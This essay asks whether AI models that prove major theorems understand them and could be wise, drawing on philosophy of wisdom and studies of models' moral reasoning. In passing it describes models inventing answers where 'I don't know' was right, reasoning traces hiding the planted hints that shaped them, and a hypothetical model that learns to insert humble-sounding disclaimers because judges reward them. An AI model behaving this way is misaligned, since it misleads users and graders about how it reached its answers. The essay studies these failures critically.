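The theorems are the hardest thing for the sceptic to explain. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July the model Fable had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years. In October OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November.

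The Jacobian result, the easiest to follow, concerns maps that take in three numbers and give back three numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The numbers may be complex, but ordinary ones are enough here. A map's Jacobian measures how much the map stretches or squashes space around each point. If the Jacobian isn't zero at a point, no two inputs close to that point give the same output. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

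With a single number in and out, this is obviously true. The Jacobian is then just the slope of a graph, and a graph with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, which never takes the same value twice. With two numbers, nobody knows. With three, the conjecture is false. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. Calling the inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, and writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are

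u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). You can check this by hand. For the second input, for example, the last output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Finding the map is much harder. Its formulas multiply together as many as seven variables at a time. The Jacobian of a map that size can have as many as 1,330 terms, and all but one must cancel. Each of the three outputs has at most 120 coefficients to choose, or 360 in all, so there are far more conditions than choices. Tao calls the cancellation, when presented in this form, "a massive miracle" and thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find the map. Even if every coefficient could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁶⁰ maps to try.

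A look-up table can't explain this, because no table contained the map. The idea that a model does well only near its training examples can't explain it either, unless "near" is stretched to include a refutation that mathematicians had failed to find for 87 years.

A sceptic can still object that the models relied on human work. Goldberg thinks a key reason for their success is that they have absorbed all of past mathematics, which no person could do. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in the results for this reason. He mentions a breakthrough in the equations of fluid flow for which Tristan Buckmaster, who helped make it, gave considerable credit to the ideas of two earlier mathematicians. This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but it gives little support to the claim that the models can't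 reason, since human mathematicians also build on what they have read.

Models can find proofs as well as counterexamples. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous AI results so far were counterexamples, though he added that models could also find difficult proofs. His observation was soon out of date, because the results on local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis are both proofs. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* says that a counterexample requires a single object and permission to keep guessing, but the Jacobian map shows how little guessing can achieve by itself.

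### Does the prover understand the proof?

Given unlimited time, a program that ran every possible string of symbols through a proof checker would prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding anything. So understanding can't consist in finding a correct proof. But that program is as impractical as Blockhead. Any system that finds such a proof within days or weeks must have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones, and that ability is a large part of what we mean by a mathematician's understanding of a problem.

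How large a part depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is an ability, a model that settles a question nobody else could has passed a harder test than any exam. If understanding requires the right inner model, the proof is good indirect evidence that the system contains something that reflects the structure of the problem. But we can't tell from the proof what that something is or how far it extends. We could learn more by asking Woodward's kind of question. Someone who understood the Jacobian map could say which of its features make the terms cancel, and what would go wrong if one tried the same trick with two numbers. Others have since explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation so that as little of it as possible seems miraculous. If a model could explain its own discovery that way, and then use the explanation to construct other examples,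 a sceptic would have very little reason left to deny that it understands this piece of mathematics.

The Riemann proof was joint work between Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, so it isn't a test of Claude's understanding alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

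### Do people understand what the machine found?

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof in Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checkers accepted this one. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

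Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to check that the final statement is the one they wanted proved. Two of the organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the statement as the classical conjecture. So mathematicians understand what the theorem states and know that it is true, but they don't understand why it is true.

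This worried 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, two months earlier. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that models can now solve major problems but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify over years of talks and discussion until it was fit for a textbook. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can do this, a solution is no longer a sure sign of new insight.

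The reasoning is close to that of Mancoridis and colleagues. A solved problem served as a kind of keystone for a whole profession, because a person couldn't solve it without the insight. But the medallists are complaining that people lack understanding. They don't claim that the machines lack it, and they even write of "AI-conceived ideas".

Whether a model understands its proof and whether people understand it are easy to confuse, but neither answer follows from the other. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki, whose purported proof of a famous conjecture about whole numbers has never been absorbed by other mathematicians. If the proof is valid, as Cohn supposes for the sake of argument, then Mochizuki understands something his colleagues don't, and their bafflement is no evidence against him. Similarly, 250,000 unreadable pages are some evidence that Claude can't explain what it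 was doing, but not that it didn't understand it, though people often discover that they haven't understood something when they try to explain it. The reverse is also possible, since mathematicians now understand the Jacobian map quite well, whether or not Fable ever did.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections won't hold up over time. In his reply, one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but holds that what counts as understanding changes. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of basic objects in algebra, is the work of many mathematicians and runs to thousands of pages, and no single person can fully understand it. Mathematicians constantly use theorems they haven't fully understood. They could build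 on machine proofs in the same way, and choose which ones were worth the effort to understand.

Nguyen is right that nobody understands everything they rely on. But whoever wrote each part of the classification understood it and could answer questions about it. The Riemann proof may contain large stretches that no person has ever followed, which is a new kind of situation.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign the letter for a different reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems mainly to understand to those who seek understanding mainly to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group, to which he largely belongs, that they have the wrong temperament.

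He does agree that one learns a great deal from attempting a problem, whether or not one solves it. When he was about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies among other things that two cubes never add up to a third. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on. From 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 he would have got

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

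6, 6

and the last row stays at 6 for ever. He had found a general rule about powers, and when his teachers reached the topic years later he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. The boy failed to prove the theorem and came away with some understanding. A person who asks a model for the proof today may get the theorem and none of the understanding, and that would be so even if the model understood it perfectly.

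### Abilities in an unfamiliar order

People acquire abilities in a fairly predictable order. Nobody learns to prove theorems in algebraic geometry before they can count, follow instructions and recognize that two kilograms is more than one. So when someone fails at something simple, we reasonably doubt their apparent success at something harder earlier, and suspect they copied the answer.

Training doesn't impose this order on a language model. It may have been trained on every paper in a branch of algebra but on very few River Crossing puzzles. Gowers has spent years with a group in Cambridge trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. He admits that language models now prove such theorems without any of those insights. If they do it differently from people, there is no reason to expect them to have picked up all the simpler skills that people learn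 along the way.

On this explanation, the models' abilities are real but strangely distributed. That makes the contrast between feathers and theorems much less telling, because they are different subjects, and failing at one tells us little about the other. The explanation is much weaker for failures within a single subject. If a model can define a slant rhyme but can't produce one, an unusual order of learning doesn't explain the gap, because both tasks call on the same knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz's committee is a better guess for such cases, with cruder mechanisms sometimes producing the answer in place of one that gets rhymes right.

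To be credible, the explanation should also predict where failures will cluster, for instance where training text is scarce or where nothing in training checked the answers. Otherwise, anyone could defend a model by calling each success an ability and each failure a quirk of distribution. ARC-AGI-3 was a fair test of the prediction about scarce text. In March the prediction held, and models could barely play games that nobody had written about. By November they could play most of them. The scores alone don't show whether the models had learned something more general than familiar cases or their developers had trained them on many similar games.

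## What would it take for a machine to be wise?

A model that can prove a famous theorem may still give foolish advice about a marriage. People worried that words could sound wiser than their source long before there were computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (available in English translation on Perseus, an online library of ancient texts), Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and promises King Thamus that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people will stop using their memories and, because they will read many things without a teacher, will have "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

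Thamus is talking about readers, but he could say the same of people who get all their opinions from a chatbot. Socrates then criticises writing itself. He compares it to a painted figure, which looks alive but doesn't answer questions. A text likewise only repeats the same words. It reaches people who understand it and people who don't, with no way to choose its readers. When someone attacks it unfairly, its author has to defend it.

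A book of proverbs may contain "look before you leap" on one page and "he who hesitates is lost" on another, and a reader with a job offer can't ask it which one applies. The reader can ask a language model, which can explain the choice differently to a child and to a lawyer and defend its answer against objections, though it may also give in too easily. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that only the living speech of someone who knows the subject can do these things. Since models can do them, anyone who denies that models are wise needs reasons other than the ones Plato gave against books.

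Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories. Socrates replies that people long ago were content to listen to an oak or a rock if it told the truth. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects sound advice because of where it came from. But the reply only helps listeners who can tell whether the advice is sound. With advice about how to live, we often can't tell until much later, so we have a reason to care whether the adviser is wise.

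### Knowing what you don't know

In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that no one is wiser than Socrates. This puzzles him, because he doesn't think he is wise, so he questions politicians, poets and craftsmen. They all know less than they claim. The craftsmen do know their crafts, but they also claim to know things far outside them. Socrates at least doesn't claim knowledge that he lacks.

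A chatbot is rather like the craftsmen if it excels at algebra and then tells someone, in the same assured tone, whether to leave her husband. But modesty alone wouldn't make it wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) considers the theory that people are wise to the extent that they believe they aren't, and objects that many people who believe they aren't wise are right. A developer could also easily make a chatbot meet this standard by instructing it to begin every reply with a confession of ignorance.

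An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Wisdom*, by the philosopher Sharon Ryan, discusses a more demanding theory, on which wise people believe they know something exactly when they do know it. A model that guesses confidently because its training rewarded guessing would fail this test. So would every wise person in history, since all of them were sometimes wrong about what they knew. Someone who knows only a few unimportant things could pass it. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, imagines a person who knows the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth and is perfectly accurate about what she does and doesn't know. She would be no help to anyone deciding whether to have children. Knowing your limits is probably part of being wise, but a wise person must also know something about how to live.

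### Why the young are better at geometry

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself, meaning what contributes to a good life in general and not just to health or strength. He thought philosophers like Thales lacked it because they knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage.

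Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, won't make anybody healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for you is more likely to succeed. GPT-4o had a similar problem when it told the unemployed 31-year-old to text friends who were fed up with him.

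In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom. He explains that we get to know particulars through experience, which takes time. A gifted teenager can follow a proof but can't deduce from any premises that a proud friend will resent an offer of money.

Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, points out that it sounds wrong to call someone wise about mathematics, although there can be wise gardeners and stock analysts. He thinks this is because mathematical questions can be answered with certainty, while we need wisdom where it is unclear what matters most or how to achieve it. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing about whether models are wise from the theorems they have proved.

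A language model looks like an extreme case of Aristotle's young geometer, since it can prove theorems but hasn't lived at all. Yet its training text contains accounts of millions of divorces, redundancies and family quarrels, far more than anyone could live through. Whether reading about them can replace experience depends on what experience teaches. Grimm argues that it teaches us how much things matter. You might think losing your job would be one of the worst things that could happen, then lose it, get through, and realise that losing your friends or your health would have been much worse. Grimm adds that old people can help the rest of us value things correctly by providing evidence of what different possibilities are like. If they can do this by telling us, a model could presumably learn some of what they know from what they have written.

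Aristotle would have had doubts. Later in the *Ethics* he says that beginners in a science can string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because the knowledge has to become part of them, and that even a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles. Some modern philosophers also think that someone who knows how to live well only from what other people have said is neither wise nor able to act as a wise adviser. They have a point, because a beginner who has only learned the phrases will probably go wrong when a case differs from the ones in the textbook. This is a reason to test a model on unusual cases, but it doesn't show in advance that the model will fail them.

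Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill in reaching whatever goal you have. In his view, a scoundrel can be clever but not practically wise, because practical wisdom includes having good goals.

### Must the wise live well?

Modern philosophers mostly agree that wise people know a good deal about living well, or at least have well-founded beliefs about it. They disagree about whether wise people must also live by what they know.

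Ryan has changed her mind about what wisdom requires. According to Whitcomb, her 1996 theory required a wise person to be a free agent who knows how to live well and does so because of that knowledge. In 1999 she required only the knowledge and an appreciation of the value of living well. In 2012 she dropped the requirement of knowledge too, since nobody can know something false, and Socrates and Confucius must have been wrong about many things. Her 2012 theory requires justified beliefs about how to live and about a range of academic subjects, very few unjustified beliefs, and a commitment to living rationally.

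Whitcomb thinks that practical wisdom is just knowing how to live well. In his example, a wise man takes a drug that saves his life but makes him so depressed that he only wants to sit alone in a dark room. He hasn't forgotten anything, and with some prodding he still gives visitors good advice. Whitcomb doubts that the man has lost his wisdom. He also thinks that a wise being could be evil. The devil Mephistopheles knows which advice will ruin Faust, so he presumably also knows which advice would help Faust.

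Ryan replies that it is irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try, and that such irrationality is incompatible with wisdom. The depressed man may be clever and worth listening to, but on her view he isn't wise if he doesn't care at all.

Grimm thinks that wisdom requires at least three kinds of knowledge:

- what is good or important for well-being
- where you stand in relation to those things
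- a strategy for getting them

The second kind of knowledge is easy to overlook. Grimm gives the example of Smith, who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important but wrongly believes that he has one, though his selfishness has been damaging his marriage for years. Grimm thinks living by this knowledge matters a great deal, but he isn't sure anyone could have all three kinds of knowledge and fail to act on them.

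A book of proverbs isn't wise on any of these theories, and we can call it wise only because wise people wrote it. It may record what is important in life and some good ways to get it, but the book doesn't know any of this, and nothing in it describes a particular reader's situation.

The theories differ on whether a language model could be wise. Whitcomb's is the most favourable. If a model can know things at all, it could know how to live well without living, and it would be rather like the man in the dark room. Whitcomb holds that wise people tend to give good advice, so reliably good advice would be evidence, though not proof, of a model's wisdom. Ryan's 1996 theory excludes any model that has no life to live well or badly. Her 2012 theory is harder to apply. A model may follow sensible principles consistently, but it is a stretch to call this a commitment to living rationally.

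Grimm's second condition also seems to exclude models, since it isn't clear that a model has any well-being of its own. But Grimm allows that the well-being in question may be a whole community's, and an adviser mainly needs to know where the other person stands. This is hard for a chatbot that has only Smith's typed words. Smith would tell it that his marriage was fine, whereas a friend who had been to dinner would know better. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse says that practically wise people can see that someone is hurt or frightened behind a smile, but the chatbot can't see Smith's face or his wife's. A human adviser answering letters couldn't either, so this handicap comes from how people use chatbots, not from what chatbots are. The chatbot could also ask Smith what his wife would say.

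### Pope Leo's denial

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, denies that a machine's advice could come from wisdom, however good it is. He makes the case in a single paragraph, and his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. People grow in wisdom by letting life shape them, through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity.
2. AI systems have no experiences, no body and no relationships in which to mature. They also have no conscience and bear no responsibility for the consequences of what they do.
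3. When a machine "learns", it adapts statistically to data and feedback, and this involves no inner growth.

*Conclusion:* AI systems can simulate empathy and understanding, but they lack the perspective from which people grow wise.

Later in the encyclical he adds that people can discover a new wisdom in rejection, illness and bereavement, and that the lessons of a life leave marks on us like scars. Some philosophers partly agree. Jason Baehr, for example, argues that suffering can help a humble person become wiser.

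The first premise describes how people become wise, which doesn't rule out other ways. Children learn to add by counting on their fingers, but addition doesn't require fingers. Leo's argument therefore works only if at least one of the things in his second premise is essential to wisdom itself, and this is much more plausible for some of them than for others.

A **body** is the least plausible requirement for wisdom. Ryan, Whitcomb and Grimm don't require one, and the Stoics held that a wise person could live well even while being tortured on the rack. People learn about pain, ageing and other people's limits through having a body, but the experience is what makes them wiser, and the body is only how they came to have it.

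**Experience** can mean conscious feeling or simply having been through things. Whether someone can understand grief without feeling anything is part of the wider dispute about understanding and consciousness. Aristotle thought the young lacked experience in the second sense. Such experience clearly isn't enough for wisdom, because, as Grimm notes, nearly everyone who reaches old age has wide experience of life, and far fewer people become wise. It may still be necessary for learning what people seldom put into words, such as when a friend wants company rather than advice. It is less clear why a model would have to go through the many things that people do write down.

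Whitcomb and Aristotle would disagree about whether wisdom requires a **conscience**. Suppose a system is equally good at working out how to comfort a widow and how to cheat her, and has no preference between them. Whitcomb could call it wise, while Aristotle would call it clever. Aristotle's usage seems closer to what people want from a wise adviser, since Faust would have been better off with a less clever adviser who wished him well than with Mephistopheles. Leo adds that AI systems don't judge good and evil. They certainly produce moral judgements, and researchers have run experiments on how good these are and what produces them.

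Apart from the body, **responsibility** seems to matter least. A stranger on a train can give you wise advice, get off at the next stop and never face the consequences. The people who answered the unemployed man on the forum weren't risking anything either. Responsibility matters a great deal when someone has to answer for bad advice, but an adviser can be wise without it.

Leo's third premise is difficult to assess, partly because of his own warning that statements about AI quickly become outdated and that even the designers of these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work. If he is right, nobody is in a good position to say that training produces nothing like inner growth.

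### Wisdom as a way of handling intractable problems

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), the psychologists and computer scientists Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that wisdom helps people with intractable problems, which no calculation can solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves conflicting values with no common scale, such as money and loyalty. It may also be intractable because you can't list the possible outcomes, because the choice may change what you want, as having a child can, or because the situation is unlike anything you have met before. Whether the 31-year-old should spend his savings on training as a fitness instructor is intractable in at least two of these ways.

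People deal with such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which suggest an answer. These include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal methods such as a medical risk score. Different strategies often suggest different answers, as proverbs do. People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones. They use these to seek missing information, choose between conflicting answers, and check that the result makes sense.

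One of the examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who has a puzzling patient. She could follow the rule "trust your judgement" or the rule "trust knowledgeable experts". What she does is this:

1. She recognises that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms, so her usual methods may not work. (Johnson and colleagues call this intellectual humility.)
2. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. (Perspective seeking.)
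3. She considers whether the patient's unusual situation makes her colleague's expertise less relevant. (Context adaptability.)
4. She decides that he is right and adopts his view. (Epistemic deference.)

Daphne usually knows more than her junior colleagues, so she would do badly if she always deferred to them. Her wisdom lies in recognising that this case is an exception. A book of proverbs might contain both of her rules, but on this account it lacks wisdom because it has no means of choosing between them. This explanation doesn't mention suffering, a body or a conscience.

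Johnson and colleagues think that AI systems are especially weak at this sort of metacognition. They cite studies in which language models made up answers when the right response was "I don't know", and misjudged both their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. Models did have some rudimentary skills, such as sorting mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" also led it to consider its likely errors and biases, which suggests that it already had useful information but didn't use it until prompted. Most of the studies are from 2024 and 2025, so they are poor evidence about the best current models.

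Johnson and colleagues' argument about training doesn't depend on the age of the models. Developers usually reward a model for its output, not for the process that produced it. A human judge may like a reply for the wrong reasons, so training may produce a system that copies a wise person's decisions without the thinking behind them. Johnson and colleagues say that such a system would often emulate a wise human but "would not itself be metacognitively wise".

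They also suspect that the design of language models may prevent training from giving them human-level metacognition, just as no amount of conversation could teach a squirrel to talk. Their reason, that models lack explicit planning, is less convincing. They concede that a model can plan a rhyme ahead, and a model with a reasoning trace can write a plan, find a fault in it and start again.

One of their remedies is to have a model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only when both are right. The experiments in which reasoning traces left out planted hints show how this could fail. A model trained this way might learn to write "I may be out of my depth here" whenever judges favor it, even when the statement has no effect on its answer. To test for this, researchers would have to remove the statement, or the internal activity behind it, and see whether the advice changed.

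### Can strategies replace a life?

Leo could object that these strategies serve bad purposes as well as good ones. In another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a political consultant named Ron imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused the loss. This would be equally good planning if the candidate were corrupt, so Aristotle would want to know more about the candidate before calling Ron wise. Swartwood (2020) makes a related criticism of the tests that psychologists use to measure wisdom, arguing that they measure, at best, some of the characteristics that practical wisdom requires.

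Johnson and colleagues accept that wisdom involves more than metacognition, and that most psychological accounts of it also include concern for others. They point to evidence that people who are good at wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might too. But one explanation they offer for this link is that considering others benefits people who will deal with the same partners again or have a reputation to protect. A chatbot that forgets each user when the conversation ends is in neither position, so we can't assume the link would hold for it.

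Johnson and colleagues also have a good reply to Leo. If living through things made people wise, most old people would be wise. Wisdom seems to depend on what people do with their experience, such as whether they admit mistakes and listen to those who see things differently. Johnson and colleagues can describe these habits as strategies, and nothing in that description rules out a machine that has them.

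Leo can answer that people learn these habits by living with the results of their choices. Johnson and colleagues should take this seriously, because it also concerns how skills develop. Swartwood compares wisdom to the expertise of firefighters, who learn to make good decisions under pressure. The philosopher Matt Stichter discusses a problem for such comparisons, which is that skills develop through feedback, and it is hard to find out whether you made the right moral decision. People do get some feedback on how they treat each other, such as when a friend stops calling or a marriage recovers. GPT-4o got no feedback about the man of 31, and neither did the people who rated its advice.

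Developers could provide some of this feedback. A chatbot could record its advice, ask people months later how things turned out, and train further on the results. It would then learn from its mistakes about people's lives as well as from raters' impressions of its replies. That would meet much of the objection on Johnson and colleagues' terms. Leo would probably still call it statistical adaptation, because the chatbot would not have suffered from its mistakes.

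## Can good judgement be told apart from its imitation?

People choosing an adviser usually have to judge by how the advice reads, and language models do well by that measure. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column written by a professional philosopher. The readers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

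Readers' ratings depend partly on who they think wrote the advice. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a model had written it, whoever the real author was. Even so, they preferred the model's justifications in especially hard moral cases.

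### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* that such results don't show that a model has good moral judgement. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving such answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. This applies to morality the general distinction between performance and competence, which Freire and colleagues trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

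A model could perform well without competence, because its training text contains most of the moral puzzles philosophers have published, along with people's answers to them. The model may be working through a problem or reproducing the pattern of those answers, and the two can look the same. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

Their remedy is to write new questions that a model would get wrong if it copied a familiar pattern. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and a co-author of the paper, explained the approach to his university's UAB Reporter (2026), which mentions an example about artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. In one possible version, a married man is infertile, so his own father donates sperm, and the man's wife has a son. The man will raise the boy as his own, but genetically they are half-brothers.

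Most writing about family members who have children together is about incest, so a model that copied its answer from that writing would probably warn about inbreeding. The warning doesn't apply here, because inbreeding requires a child's genetic parents to be related, and the donor and his daughter-in-law are not. A sensible adviser would ask other things, such as whether the wife feels free to refuse and what the family will tell the boy.

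One good answer could still be luck, so the next step is to change details of the case one at a time:

| Change to the case | Should it affect the advice? |
|---|---|
| The father-in-law pays the couple's rent and has hinted that he might stop | Yes |
| The couple plan never to tell the boy | Yes, on most views |
| The clinic appointment is on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No |
| The question is multiple choice, not open-ended | No |

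The last row is there because models have failed it. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same moral question depending on whether it was multiple choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports a similar problem with dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, where very small changes to the labels in the prompt altered which lives the models seemed to value more.

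Changing enough details of a case makes memory an implausible explanation for a model's success. Ten details that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of the case, and nobody has published answers to them all. A model that responded to the right details across all of them would have to be tracking those details somehow.

May's standard is that a model should be "sensitive to morally relevant reasons", and a model that passed such tests would go a long way towards meeting it. He doesn't think current systems meet this standard, but thinks future ones might. However, the tests wouldn't distinguish practical wisdom from what Aristotle called cleverness, because they can't show that a model cares about anyone. Freire and colleagues mention a stronger sense of moral competence, which includes motivation and concern for others, and say current models lack it.

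Haas and colleagues also concede that even a clever question cannot remove moral disagreement. Norms vary between cultures, and thoughtful people might disagree about the insemination case even after hearing every detail. They suggest that researchers may need to write tests of moral competence for particular cultures.

### Noticing what matters

Whoever writes a dilemma for publication chooses which facts to include, and so does part of an adviser's work. People who ask for advice tend to mix the important fact in with unimportant ones, or not to realise that it is important. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find that fact.

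In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from models. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five tasks, and several did better.

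The second experiment used 12 new cases, adapted from unpublished stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time 586 people judged the answers, some of which came from professional moral philosophers.

Kilov and colleagues give each model a score, *β*, relative to the ordinary people's answers. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer is

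1 / (1 + e^(−*β*))

so a score of zero means 50 per cent. Converted in this way, the results for identifying the relevant features were:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

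Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. That description fits Claude's result, though even Claude's answer would have won about two comparisons in five. The models were weak at noticing relevant features, but once they had picked some out, they did about as well as people at explaining why those features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. This weakness is a handicap in an adviser, because even a well-argued recommendation is bad advice if it rests on the wrong facts.

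In both experiments, several people answered each case and the researchers used the best human answer, but they used each model's first answer. This can't explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, but it means they lost to good human answers rather than typical ones.

More surprisingly, the philosophers did no better than anybody else. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday cases. But the judges were members of the public and may not have recognised better answers. If so, they might also have missed real differences between the models' answers and people's.

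### Marking the reasons

Few researchers had tested this kind of noticing before. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with some supposedly correct answer. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Snoswell et al. judged that only one gave models raw information and left them to find the morally relevant parts. They compared the usual method to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then marking it on the rest.

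Their main objection to marking verdicts is that many moral questions have no agreed answer. If reasonable people disagree about whether to move an ageing parent into a home, a model that matches the majority hasn't thereby judged well. They propose asking of a model what we ask of one another, which is to be reasonable. A reasonable adviser, on their account,

- reaches verdicts within the range that reasonable people could accept
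- supports them with adequate reasons
- treats morally similar cases alike
- makes understandable mistakes when it makes them.

They add that the reasons a model gives should be the ones that led to its verdict. None of the 69 papers tested whether a model's justification had anything to do with how it reached its verdict. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiments with planted hints so that the hint is a remark that the user hopes to hear "put her in a home".

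*MoReBench*, a large test from 2025, grades a model's reasons instead of its verdicts. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover, and an automated judge checks the model's answer against that list. Strong models typically scored between 60 and 75 per cent. According to Scale AI's *MoReBench* page, the results had little to do with how well models did at mathematics and coding, so skill in those areas is a poor guide to a model's moral reasoning.

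Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these marks are misleadingly low. (Lazar also worked on the two more sceptical papers.) They gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the list of points for a dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary answers had covered 71 per cent of the philosophers' lists, but its own lists for the same dilemmas covered 89 per cent. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, went from 54 to 81 per cent.

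They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points broke the test's rule that a point should be general enough for most good answers to include it. Some combined two requirements or required a particular phrasing. After they had language models rewrite those points, the average mark rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

The rewriting makes it hard to use the low marks as evidence that models reason badly, but it is weaker evidence that they reason well. After the rewriting, the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5 per cent and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest in the study, scored 89.9. A test that can't separate those two probably measures whether a model knows the usual considerations, which we would expect a good imitator to know. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons. They also point out that nobody gave the original test to people,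 so we don't know whether 60 per cent is better or worse than a person would score.

The gap between Claude's lists and its answers matters for advice. Part of it is harmless, because a good answer leaves out minor points that a list can include. But someone who asks a chatbot about their mother sees only the answer. If it leaves out an important consideration, the user doesn't benefit from the model's ability to name it. Snoswell and colleagues describe a related gap between what models understand about morality and how they behave.

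### Forecasts and research proposals

Moral questions are awkward tests of judgement because critics can always dispute the marking. Forecasting avoids this problem. A forecaster estimating the chance that a government will fall by August has to weigh conflicting evidence and decide which sources to believe, and by September everyone knows whether it fell. A model also can't have memorised the answer, because the event hadn't occurred when it was trained.

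The latest comparison, Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026), compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals scored 0.26 points a question higher, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

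A bot could do some of this by copying, for example by looking up the odds on a betting market. But deciding how far to trust the market requires judgement, and professionals can look up the same odds.

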